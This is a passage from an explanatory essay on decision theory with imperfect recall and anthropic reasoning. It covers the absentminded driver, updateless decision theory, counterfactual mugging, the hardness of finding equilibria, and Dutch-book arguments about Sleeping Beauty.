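The posterior is needed here because the group's total counts every decider who switches, and some worlds have more of them than others. Under the best policy, no lone change brings a gain, because if one did, a small enough ε would raise the ex ante value.

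The driver's figures fit the formula too. When he continues with probability *p*, the ex ante value changes at a rate of 4 − 6*p* as *p* increases. The updated gain from continuing rather than exiting on one occasion is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), where 1 + *p* is the expected number of exits he reaches. Both are zero at *p* = 2/3.

The result fails if the driver uses a halfer's credence. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a rule that fixes the probability of each complete route and divides it evenly among the exits on that route. On the 2/3 plan, this gives the driver a credence of 2/3 in being at the first exit. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would depart from the best plan even though he is changing only one turn. In this method, therefore, the decider keeps to the plan because he updates by thirding.

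Randomising is also essential, because neither always exiting nor always continuing is an equilibrium. Always continuing is the better of the two plans and is worth 1. But a driver who follows it should assign probability 1/2 to being at each exit, so leaving the highway just this once has an expected value of 2. A driver who always exits would know that he was at the first exit and could get home by continuing just this once. Wei Dai counts the instability of both plans against the method and asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. He concedes that this approach makes no use of the probability of being at the first exit, which he finds unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

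In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board found another limit of the theorem, which assumes that the situations a person can't tell apart form groups that don't overlap. The theorem can fail for someone who would recognise the first exit but, at the second, couldn't tell which exit it was.

The economist Andrew McLennan published the corresponding result for groups in 1998. In a common-interest game, the combination of choices with the highest shared payoff must be an equilibrium, because any departure that helped one player would raise the shared payoff above its maximum. Less obviously, when players have to follow the same policy because nothing distinguishes them, the best policy they can share is also an equilibrium. This holds even though a player who departs alone makes their policies differ, which the group couldn't do together. Gilboa's two agents could get 2 by taking different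 roles. The most a shared policy can give them is 4/3, and neither can improve on that alone.

These theorems guarantee that the ten people's best plan, "nay", survives the update. A policy can also survive the update without being the best plan, as the other two equilibria show. If everyone is saying "yea", a small increase in the rate of "nay" lowers the expected donation, so only a large joint move would improve on "yea". The equilibrium at 0.71 is the worst of all the policies the ten could share. Small changes there make almost no difference because the slope of the expected donation is zero at a minimum, just as it is at a maximum.

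### Deciders who are only partly alike

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem covers repeated choices under a single policy. Cooper and colleagues ask how far it extends to cases where other people or predictors merely resemble the agent. For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, who can't tell whether they are the simulation or the real person and assigns probability 1/2 to each. Taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real. An agent who follows causal decision theory therefore expects to get $499,500 more by taking one box than by taking both.

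Looser resemblances need a *dependence function*, a rule F that gives another person's policy for each policy the agent might adopt. For an exact copy, F(*p*) = *p*. The main example is Dorothea's prisoner's dilemma with her twin, now including the memory loss. Theodora takes a drug and decides twice, without remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora does so on each occasion with probability:

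- F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Cooper and colleagues show that Theodora, the less decisive twin from the earlier variant, behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, found the majority choice, and followed it with probability 5/6. Two awakenings give six simulations, and the real Dorothea brings the total to seven decision points, so thirding gives Dorothea a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

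If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree. Cooperating then makes Theodora more likely to cooperate on that occasion, and Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora also cooperates on the other. Putting these together, cooperating rather than defecting is worth:

- 6/7 × 4*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − 1/7 × 2

This is zero when *p* is about 0.36 or about 0.88, and both are equilibria. Certain defection, where *p* is 0, is also an equilibrium, because cooperating would then lose 2/7. Before anything happens, Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19 to her. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. The equilibrium at 0.36 is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy available, like the one at 0.71 in the ten-person problem.

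Simulations can reproduce a resemblance exactly only if F is a polynomial with no negative coefficients when written in terms of the probabilities of the available actions. But using more simulations can approximate any continuous F as closely as one likes. Cooper and colleagues also give a rule for any differentiable F that needs no simulations, called *generalised generalised thirding*. It weights each decision point by how strongly the policy there responds to small changes in the agent's own policy. The best ex ante policy is always among the equilibria that this rule produces.

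These weights are hard to regard as beliefs about where one is. Dorothea could equally well suppose that Theodora runs four simulations each time and ignores one, which would make Dorothea's chance of being simulated 8/9 without changing the evidence or the recommended policies. Cooper and colleagues also need the weights to include people the agent could tell apart from herself. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can look down and rule out being Theodora, and a causal chooser who did so would go back to defecting.

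Ruth doesn't need beliefs of this kind, because everyone in the ten-person problem wants the same result. She can know exactly who she is, judge her own answer by its effect on the donation, and still find that the best plan is an equilibrium. But Dorothea cares only about her own sentence. Her best policy works through Theodora's choice, and she can't causally affect that choice unless she might be part of Theodora's reasoning.

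The approach fails when F is discontinuous, so that a tiny change in the agent's policy can produce a large change in someone else's. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some such problems, no reasonable set of beliefs makes the best policy an equilibrium for a causal chooser. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, thinks their choice affects what that copy does, and gives no probability to situations that can't arise.

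This can happen in a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor makes two predictions and leaves the opaque box empty only if both are "two boxes". Each prediction is "one box" if the agent is certain to take one box, and "two boxes" if there is any chance that it will take both. The best policy is to take one box with certainty. But if the agent follows this policy, changing either prediction alone would still leave the box full, and taking both boxes as the real agent would gain $1,000. Departing from the policy therefore looks better to the agent, whatever probability it gives to being inside one of the predictions.

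If the predictor instead ran two ordinary simulations of the agent, the difficulty would disappear. The best policy would be to take both boxes with probability 0.0005. At that probability, the risk that both simulations take two boxes exactly balances the extra $1,000, so a causal chooser has no reason to change policy. Cooper and colleagues show that their results also depend on separate random draws. The results can fail if people who share a policy randomise together.

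### Finding an equilibrium and measuring its quality

A problem may have several equilibria, so it matters how hard they are to find and how much worse they can be than the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues proved that the equilibria of causal choice with generalised thirding are exactly the policies at which no small permitted change raises the ex ante value to first order. Optimisation researchers call these Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points. A decider can look for one by starting with any policy and repeatedly making small improvements, but in the worst case a very precise answer may take an impractical number of steps.

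Finding the best plan is harder. A fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, which is what it means for the problem to be NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even if the decider can never tell one decision point from another and the game lasts at most three moves.

Even in the easier ten-person problem, gradual improvement can end at the wrong answer. Small improvements lead to a unanimous "nay" if everyone starts by saying "yea" less than about 71% of the time, but if everyone starts above that rate, they lead to a unanimous "yea" and stop there.

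Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, place the solutions in a hierarchy: every optimal plan is an equilibrium for an evidential chooser, who may change all the choices made in indistinguishable situations together, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. The best equilibrium of either kind is therefore as good as the best plan. But they also show that if we assume the worst equilibrium both with and without perfect memory, it is NP-hard to approximate the ratio between the player's payoffs in the two cases to within any fixed factor.

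They also found that better memory can make the worst equilibrium worse. In one of their games, a forgetful player has a single equilibrium, worth 1. With perfect memory, the player has a second equilibrium, whose value can be as close to zero as one likes. The equilibrium test doesn't cover situations that the policy never reaches, so a player may avoid a good branch of the game because they plan to choose badly there, and that plan still passes the test. Berker and colleagues remove such cases with stricter tests, which also require sensible plans for situations that a player could have reached.

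In some games, every evidential equilibrium is guaranteed to achieve at least a certain fraction of the optimal value. This holds if there is a reference policy such that, whatever policy the player currently follows, switching to the reference policy in one kind of situation at a time would on average give at least λ times the optimal value minus μ times the current value. In an evidential equilibrium, no such switch can beat the current value, so the current value must be at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. If λ and μ are both 1, the player gets at least half the optimal value. The guarantee extends to causal equilibria only if no situation can recur within a single run, which excludes the absentminded driver.

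Experimental results are more encouraging than the worst cases. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 test problems, some with millions of possible positions. They include searches in which the decider must forget private information, and tests in which an AI agent can't tell a simulation from real use. Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the true optimum, finished on only 28% of the problems. Methods that look for a causal equilibrium handled many more. The most successful were versions of regret matching, which repeatedly shifts a policy towards the actions that would have done better so far. They were often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient methods and usually found policies at least as good.

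In the tabulated problems where Gurobi established the optimum, all the equilibrium methods reached it too. In three randomly generated problems that Gurobi couldn't finish within the time limit, the best policies it found were worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69, while the best results from the listed equilibrium methods were 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65. Those gaps are only 5% or 6%, but Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which both regret matching and gradient methods settle on an equilibrium that is arbitrarily bad compared with the optimum.

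## Choosing one policy for all linked decisions

Ruth can let every linked decision change along with hers instead of holding the other answers fixed. She then credits the joint choice with the whole donation and weights heads and tails by their prior probabilities. "Nay" is worth $700 and "yea" $550, as at the meeting, and she doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the others have settled on. The difficulty is that she still believes tails is 90% likely but leaves that figure out of her calculation.

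### Updateless choice

The best-known version comes from Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai describes the decider as a computer program, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and has to return an output. If S returns a certain output for X, then anything else that runs S on X gets the same output, and so does any other program that always matches S. The program should therefore choose as follows:

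1. List the possible worlds it cares about, with the probabilities they had before X arrived.
2. For each possible output, work out how every world would go if S gave that output whenever it received X.
3. Give the output with the highest expected value over all the worlds.

The program never sets a world's probability to zero because of what it has observed. If S never receives X in some world, and nothing there depends on what S would do with X, that world turns out the same for every output, so it doesn't affect the choice. Wei Dai leaves two large problems open: how a program should estimate the logical consequences of its own output, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

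A program that chooses one policy for all its linked decisions can still learn from what it observes. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the program states a probability that the ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores these predictions and rewards good calibration. The program's answer after one red ball affects its score only in the orders of drawing that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. The best policy is therefore to answer 4/9, which matches Bayes' rule. The program reaches this by choosing the answer that scores best across all the cases where it would have to give it.

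The original theory chose an output for the current input only, and the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that this sometimes fails to coordinate. Suppose two copies of a program wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and win a prize if one says A and the other says B. The copy in room 1 has no reason to prefer either letter unless it knows what the copy in room 2 will do, and vice versa. Choosing a whole policy, such as "A in room 1, B in room 2", solves this. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a revised procedure in which the program first calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, without looking at its own input. It then picks the best mapping and looks up the output for the input it received.

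Simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) keeps this procedure and drops the computer programs. A problem consists of a set of worlds with prior probabilities P(w), the situations in which someone may have to choose, the actions available in each situation, and a utility for each outcome. A policy assigns an action to every situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest value of:

- The sum over all worlds of P(w) × the utility of what the policy leads to in w

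The green rooms case has two worlds, one situation (waking in a green room) and two simple policies, saying yes and saying no. Saying yes is worth −$20, as before, and saying no is worth $0. Because all the copies in green rooms are in the same situation, no policy can give them different answers, so the theory needs no further assumption about how their decisions are linked.

The ten-person problem has ten situations, one for each person who might hear that they are a decider. That allows 1,024 policies, most of which tell some people to say "yea" and others to say "nay". The expected donation is $355 if one person says "yea" and nine say "nay", and $130 if nine say "yea" and one says "nay". Any other mixture always raises nothing on tails. No mixed policy beats the $700 from a unanimous "nay".

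### How values change the price of a bet

Armstrong also uses prior probabilities, but he starts from principles about consistent choice. His main principle is that a person can commit their later self to a decision if the later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. Beauty can therefore fix on Sunday what she will pay for a coupon at every awakening, but on Monday she can't bind her Tuesday self, who won't remember the commitment.

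In the "incubator" version of the problem, a machine creates people in identical rooms, one if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. There is no Sunday in this version. Armstrong extends the result to it on the principle that a problem's history doesn't matter if the choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. To support this, he imagines a Beauty who has forgotten everything before Monday but keeps her preferences and knowledge. If someone offered to sell her the lost memories for long enough to decide, it seems she should refuse, because nothing in them would help.

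Suppose everyone who wakes can again buy the £1 tails coupon for *x* pounds. People who cared about the total would pay up to 67p and those who cared about the average up to 50p, while for selfish people the limit can be either amount. To distinguish the selfish cases, Armstrong calls the two people the machine might create Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. The machine creates one of them on heads, with equal probability for each, and both on tails.

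| What Beauty cares about | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain of everyone created | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | 1 − 1.5*x* | 67p |
| Average gain of everyone created | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 0.5 − *x* | 50p |
| Herself, as one physical person | −*x* if the machine creates her, 0 if it creates Snow White | 1 − *x* | 0.5 − 0.75*x* | 67p |
| Herself, as one psychology | −*x*, whichever of them exists | 1 − *x* | 0.5 − *x* | 50p |

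The last two rows differ in what counts as "herself" on heads. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't care about a world that contains only Snow White, but a psychologically selfish Beauty does, because Snow White has exactly her mind. On tails, neither cares about the other copy.

All four assign 1/2 to tails in working out these prices, but two bet as a thirder would and two as a halfer would, purely because their values differ. The gap can be much larger than 17p. Of the two physical theories discussed earlier, one has a trillion times as many observers as the other. Suppose each observer can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the theory with more observers is true. Someone who cares about the total should be willing to pay almost £1, while someone who cares about the average should still pay no more than 50p.

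The results for selfish people are less well supported. Selfish copies have different preferences, since each wants the gain for itself, so the principle about commitment doesn't cover them. Armstrong adds another principle, that people should choose alike in any two problems that offer the same linked choices with the same utilities. He grants that a causal decision theorist could object that this principle treats the copies' choices as varying together. He suggests regarding it as a deal that selfish people would want everyone to follow. He also doubts that selfishness is a stable idea.

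For deciders who aren't identical, Stuart Armstrong proposes *anthropic decision theory*. Its followers accept a self-confirming linking with anyone else who would do the same, and maximise expected utility given that linking and the prior. The theory can handle some cases with infinitely many observers, such as those with bounded utilities, whereas SIA breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite.

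### Evidential choice with double halving

It is also possible to update a little and still reach the ex ante answer. Evidential decision theory with generalised double halving does this for exact copies. Suppose someone in situation I considers adopting a new rule for every occasion on which they are in I. As Tewolde and colleagues define it, the value of the new rule is:

- The sum, over all runs that pass through I, of the run's probability under the new rule × its payoff, divided by the probability of reaching I at all

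The chance of reaching I doesn't depend on what the person does there, so dividing by it scales every option equally. The sum leaves out runs that never pass through I, but changing the rule for I doesn't affect those runs. The change therefore looks good in I exactly when it looks good in advance.

The absentminded driver is certain to reach at least one exit, so updating on having reached one only means dividing by 1. His calculation is the same as the one he did in the bar, and he keeps to his plan. In the calculator bet, if the universe is large enough that some copies of the chooser see "true" whether or not X is true, the chooser still gives X a 50% probability and refuses the bet.

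Unlike whole-policy choice, this method can settle on a policy that isn't the best one. Tewolde and colleagues show that its equilibria are those of a common-interest game with one player for each situation. In such a game, an outcome can be suboptimal even though no player can improve it alone. In their example, the player chooses among L, C and R in one situation, which can occur twice, and between X and Y in another. If each letter stands for the probability of that action, the expected payoff is 5 × L × R × X + R × Y. A player who always chooses R and Y gets 1 and can't gain by changing the rule for either situation alone. Choosing L and R with equal probability and always choosing X would give 1.25, but requires changing both rules at once.

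### When people reason alike on different evidence

Ruth is not an exact copy of anyone, and the method gives the wrong answer for her. Her evidence includes the fact that she is Ruth, so double halving, like the other rules, gives her 90% for tails. If she also believes that everyone who reasons like her will give the same answer, she again compares $910 with $700 and says "yea".

Suppose the ten have forgotten their names and sit in identical rooms. Each decider knows only that someone in this position is a decider. That was certain however the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 50% and the answer is "nay". Then each decider finds a name tag. Whatever name is on it, the probability of tails rises to 90% and the answer changes to "yea", although a name has nothing to do with the coin, the payments or the shared aim.

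DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, explains what goes wrong. The proof that this method is optimal ex ante seems to need two assumptions: that other people act as you do if and only if they have exactly your evidence, and that you care about their payoffs as much as your own. The ten people break the first assumption, because they act alike on different evidence. (Conitzer has used a case of this kind to construct a sure loss.)

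This is consistent with the theorems of Tewolde and colleagues. In their model, "Ruth is a decider" would be a different situation from "Sam is a decider", and an evidential chooser changes only the decisions made in one situation. Nobody in the ten-person problem decides twice, so evidential and causal choice coincide there, and Ruth keeps to the plan if she expects the others to. But she is then treating the others' answers as fixed, so someone who believes that her answer is evidence about theirs can't rely on those theorems. Cooper and colleagues avoid the mismatch in another way. They leave observations out of their model, don't distinguish exact copies from people who merely act the same way, and judge a policy by its ex ante value.

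When people reason alike from different evidence, the evidence each person should use therefore depends on which answers she treats as linked to her own. Ruth can use everything she knows, including her name, if she holds the other answers fixed. If she assumes that all ten people's answers change with hers, she should use only the evidence that the linked deciders share. Here that evidence is "someone who reasons as I do is a decider", which leaves the probability of tails at 50%.

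The opposite mismatch also causes problems. In a case that DiGiovanni adapts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, ten people can't see one another. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a bet that, for example, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The people in red jackets all have the same relevant evidence, but unconscious differences might lead them to decide differently.

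Someone who uses the minimal-reference-class update stays at 50% on tails, because at least one person was going to see a red jacket however the coin landed. If they then count only their own winnings, they value the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2 and accept. But before the toss, each person had a 5% chance of winning $5 and a 50% chance of losing $1, so accepting was worth −$0.25. This person ignores the number of deciders, whereas Ruth counted it twice. A thirder who counted only their own winnings would put 10/11 on tails and refuse.

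DiGiovanni concludes that nobody should choose a rule for forming beliefs by whether it leads to good bets. Which rule leads to good bets depends on how closely other people's choices match yours and how much you care about those people, and neither is evidence about a coin. This is a good reason for Ruth to keep believing that tails is 90% likely. It doesn't settle whether she should act on that belief, and DiGiovanni disagrees with the updateless view about that.

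### Caring about worlds that are not actual

The dispute is sharpest in *counterfactual mugging*. Vladimir Nesov introduced this problem in March 2009, five months before Wei Dai's proposal, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Omega now tells you the coin landed heads and asks for the money. The policy of paying had an expected value before the toss of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but you already know you won't get the $10,000.

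UDT recommends paying even if Omega isn't a very good predictor, because paying is the better policy if it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential choosers both refuse to pay when Omega asks, though both would see the value of agreeing to pay if someone asked them before the toss.

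The ten-person problem has a milder form of the same structure. Compared with a unanimous "nay", a unanimous "yea" loses $600 on heads and gains $300 on tails. Its ex ante disadvantage of $150 divides up as follows:

- Worlds in which Ruth is a decider: 0.45 × $300 − 0.05 × $600 = +$105
- Worlds in which she is not: 0.05 × $300 − 0.45 × $600 = −$255

The whole case for "nay" comes from worlds that Ruth has ruled out. DiGiovanni argues that someone who faces a decision and hasn't committed to anything has no reason to choose as if those worlds were still possible, because the world in which the coin or the draw went differently doesn't exist. On this view, the choice should depend on how likely the remaining worlds are and what it implies about other people's choices in them.

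Supporters of SUDT answer that the person the organiser picks in those worlds reasons as Ruth does, so her conclusion also determines what happens there. That is true, but it doesn't explain why she should care about worlds that aren't actual. A critic can suppose that she values all outcomes equally in worlds she doesn't inhabit, in which case she will choose as if she had updated. One reply is that this equivalence fails when a choice affects whether the chooser exists, because the fixed value assigned to worlds without her then influences the decision, and ordinary updating has no counterpart to that value.

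Gary Drescher, who devised a similar case, goes further than most by arguing that one should keep using a coin toss's original probabilities after seeing the result, even in everyday decisions.

The policy has a more practical defence if the problem is repeated many times. The rounds in which Ruth isn't a decider then really happen, and always saying "nay" raises more money for the charity she cares about. Likewise, someone who meets Omega many times and always pays will gain an average of $4,950 per meeting. For a single round, the two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice as one instance of a policy or by its prospects now, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

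The ex ante view is better justified for a team than for an individual. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that it suits teams and AI agents, because each part of such an agent should judge an action by its effect on the overall payoff. The ten people are a team in this sense, since they share a single payoff. The view also has the technical advantage of not requiring beliefs about being in situations that the policy never reaches.

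### Which prior?

Judging a policy beforehand requires a date and a set of beliefs. Drescher asks how an updateless agent should choose its prior, since many priors are coherent. For the ten people the answer is easy, because they all know that the coin is fair, and "nay" is the better policy as long as the prior probability of tails is below 2/3. But suppose Ruth arrived at the meeting convinced that the coin was biased and had an 80% chance of landing tails. She would value a unanimous "yea" at $820 and want everyone to say it, while the other nine would want "nay". If each person followed the policy they judged best beforehand, the donation would be zero whenever the coin landed tails and Ruth was a decider.

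When the policy is chosen also matters, at least for a causal chooser. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal chooser who makes a plan at any time after birth will still plan to take both boxes, because the plan can't affect the prediction. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by using an evidential version of the ex ante standard, which considers what adopting a policy would indicate about the prediction.

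Choosing a single policy is harder to justify when the uncertainty is about mathematics. In Yudkowsky's green rooms problem, the "coin" is a digit of pi, which a planner with a computer could have looked up. The 50% prior is only reasonable for someone who hasn't done the calculation, and it isn't obvious why someone who has should follow a policy based on it.

### Can the method waste information?

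In principle, a policy can use any information that helps. Suppose that before the deciders answer, the organiser reads them all the same report on how the coin landed, and such reports are right 80% of the time. The policy "yea if the report is tails, nay if it is heads" has an expected value of $940 if the coin landed tails and $580 if it landed heads, an average of $760. This is better than always answering "nay", so a group that plans ahead will follow the report.

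The more serious worry is that committing to a policy can stop an agent from using what it learns about other agents. Suppose two negotiators have $100 to divide and get nothing if their demands total more than $100. Each decides in advance to demand $60 and ignore anything the other does, expecting the other to give way. When they meet, each learns that this expectation was wrong. Someone who updated would settle for $40, but both have committed not to, so both get nothing. A defender can say that they should have planned for this possibility, but they had to choose their policies before learning which kind of opponent they would face, so the quality of those policies depended on their prior beliefs.

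Choosing a whole policy can also be impractical. With twenty yes-or-no observations, there are 1,048,576 possible situations and 2^1,048,576 policies that assign a yes or no to each. No one could compare them all, so a real decider has to plan for a few broad kinds of situation and work out the rest when it comes up.

### When an agreement settles the matter

If the ten people can bind themselves at the meeting, for example by giving the organiser sealed answers, every method recommends "nay". Nobody has any evidence to update on yet, and nobody has a choice to make once the answers are sealed. DiGiovanni points out that people who update take the best act available to them, and that they will make a commitment when one is available, even if they know they would later have preferred to act otherwise.

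An agreement that relies only on trust may still leave Ruth with a reason to say "yea". If she expects the others to keep their word whatever she does, she says "nay", with or without the update. But if she regards her own breach as evidence that the others will break the agreement too, she may be tempted to break it. Suppose she uses the 90% and is sure that the others will keep the agreement if she does. She would then do better to break it only if she thought it more than about 77% likely that all eight would switch to "yea" with her. She might think so if an argument has just persuaded her to switch and she expects it to persuade them too.

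*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating loyalty to an earlier plan as a consideration separate from decision theory, something like cooperation with one's past self. This fits the ten people well if they have met and agreed, but less well if they are strangers who never met. A person created by a machine a minute ago has no past self to cooperate with.

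## Testing a rule by looking for a sure loss

Every method of choosing combines a rule for belief with a rule for choice. Philosophers often test such a pair by looking for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone following both rules would accept one at a time, but that together lose money whatever happens. Because the loss is certain, bad luck can't explain it. The book is *diachronic* if the bookmaker offers the bets at different times.

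Most of these tests use the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty is one person with one bank balance, so a conflict of interests cannot explain her losses.

### Ruling out tricks

A bookmaker who knows more than the customer can take money from anyone. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, therefore requires that the customer would still accept the bets after learning how the bookmaker decides what to offer. Suppose you think rain is 50% likely tomorrow, but the bookmaker has seen the future. The bookmaker sells you a $5 ticket that pays $10 if it rains when tomorrow will be dry, or one that pays $10 if it stays dry when tomorrow will be wet. You are sure to lose $5, but only because you didn't know how the bookmaker chose the ticket.

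Briggs argues that Joseph Halpern's proposed book against thirders breaks this condition. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, the bookmaker offers her a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, which a thirder considers fair. Together the bets lose $5 either way. But if Beauty knows that the bookmaker comes only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her probability for heads then rises to 1/2, and she refuses the bet. If the bookmaker comes on Tuesday as well, she wins $10 twice on tails and finishes $5 ahead.

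To keep the test fair, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock suggested that the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same loss of memory. The bookmaker then never knows more than she does and has to offer her the same bet at every awakening.

### Two books and four kinds of chooser

Briggs's own book meets this condition. Its stakes include small sweeteners, so that Beauty has a positive reason to accept instead of being indifferent. With a basic sweetener of 10 cents, the bets are:

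| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Bet at each awakening | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

On tails she takes the waking bet twice and wins $10.20 from it, which does not cover her loss on Sunday's bet.

Halfers and thirders both assign 1/2 to heads on Sunday, so all of them expect to gain 15 cents from the first bet and accept it. Their answers to the second depend on both of their rules. As before, a causal chooser counts only the payment from the present awakening, while an evidential chooser counts both payments on tails, or $10.20. For example:

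- Causal thirder: 1/3 × −$19.90 + 2/3 × $5.10 = −$3.23
- Evidential thirder: 1/3 × −$19.90 + 2/3 × $10.20 = +$0.17

Hitchcock had earlier devised a book with the stakes reversed. Its Sunday bet loses $14.80 on heads and wins $15.10 on tails, and its waking bet wins $10.10 on heads and loses $9.90 on tails. Accepting everything again costs $4.70 either way. The table gives the value that each kind of chooser puts on the two waking bets:

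| Beauty's rules | Briggs's waking bet | Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, causal | −$7.40 | +$0.10 |
| Halfer, evidential | −$4.85 | −$4.85 |
| Thirder, causal | −$3.23 | −$3.23 |
| Thirder, evidential | +$0.17 | −$9.83 |

Only the evidential thirder accepts both of Briggs's bets, and only the causal halfer accepts both of Hitchcock's. The evidential halfer and the causal thirder refuse the waking bet in each book. Briggs proved that these two are safe from every Dutch book, but the proof depends on the assumption that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes.

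The proof depends on the fact that the causal thirder and the evidential halfer accept exactly the same bets. Both accept a waking bet when the following sum is positive:

- The sum over all worlds of the prior probability × the number of awakenings × the payment at each awakening

This is the ex ante value of accepting the bet at every awakening. If each bet in a set has a positive expected value under the same prior, so does the whole set, which therefore can't lose in every world.

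The same fact prevents the test from settling whether Beauty should say 1/2 or 1/3. Arntzenius had already pointed out that a probability of 1/2 doesn't commit her to betting at even odds if she expects to lose twice on tails. Briggs concludes that evidential choosers should say 1/2 and causal choosers should say 1/3.

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, argues that causal choice doesn't suit Beauty's situation, because on Monday she hasn't yet made Tuesday's decision and it is odd to treat that decision as fixed. Zhang also points out that a causal halfer who foresees accepting Hitchcock's bet on both days expects to lose money whatever she does now. With a 10-cent sweetener, accepting is worth −$4.85 to her and refusing −$4.95. Zhang thinks she would rather leave the experiment. But the test didn't include that option, and a causal thirder doesn't need it because she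 refuses the bet. The objections therefore support 1/2 only for someone who already has good reason to choose evidentially.

Another weakness of Zhang's position is that it has Beauty raise her probability for heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust devised a Dutch book against halfers who do this. For example, suppose Beauty takes a Sunday bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. On Monday the experimenter always tells her the day, and the bookmaker offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. This bet is fair if her probability for heads is 2/3, so she would accept it on slightly better terms, and the two bets together would lose about $5 either way. Using evidential decision theory doesn't help, because she takes the second bet only once. A double halver would refuse the second bet because her probability for heads stays at 1/2.

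### Linked choices with different evidence

The assumption that Beauty always wakes with the same information protects the evidential halfer. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, removes it. In his version, the experimenter wakes her on both days, with her memory erased in between, and the rooms have different colours. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Four sequences are equally likely:

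| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −$24 | 2 × $9 | 2 × $9 | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The bookmaker offers the second bet whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, and never in a grey one. Everyone accepts the Sunday bet, which has an expected gain of $1.

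Now suppose she wakes in a white room. She can rule out "black, grey", and each of the other three sequences contains exactly one white awakening. Counting awakenings therefore makes no difference, so halfers and thirders agree on 1/3 for each sequence. That makes it 2/3 likely that the second coin called for the opposite colour. The white and black rooms are alike in every way that matters to the bet, so an evidential chooser also expects to give the same answer in both:

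- Causal: 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2
- Evidential: 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4

The evidential chooser accepts in a white room, and she accepts in a black room for the same reason. But the policy of accepting in both had an ex ante value of 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3. When she is in a white room, she counts the money she would make in black rooms but leaves out "black, grey", the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money.

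In the original problem, the evidential halfer can safely count the payments from both awakenings, because she gives no extra weight to worlds with two awakenings. In the white room, she still counts both payments, but no sequence contains a second white awakening that she could leave out of her weighting. As in Ruth's case, the trouble arises because her choices are linked across situations she can tell apart.

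A sheet of coloured paper has the same effect. In Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, a second toss decides whether Beauty sees red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, a halfer who updates only by ruling out worlds is left with three equally likely ones, and heads has probability 1/3 because it occurs in only one of them. If she expects to choose alike on red and on blue, she now values Briggs's waking bet at +$0.17 and loses $4.70 for certain. Zhang accepts the 1/3 given red but says that the overall probability of heads is still 1/2, since on tails Beauty sees both colours. This does not protect her from the loss, because she sees one colour or the other every time she has to bet.

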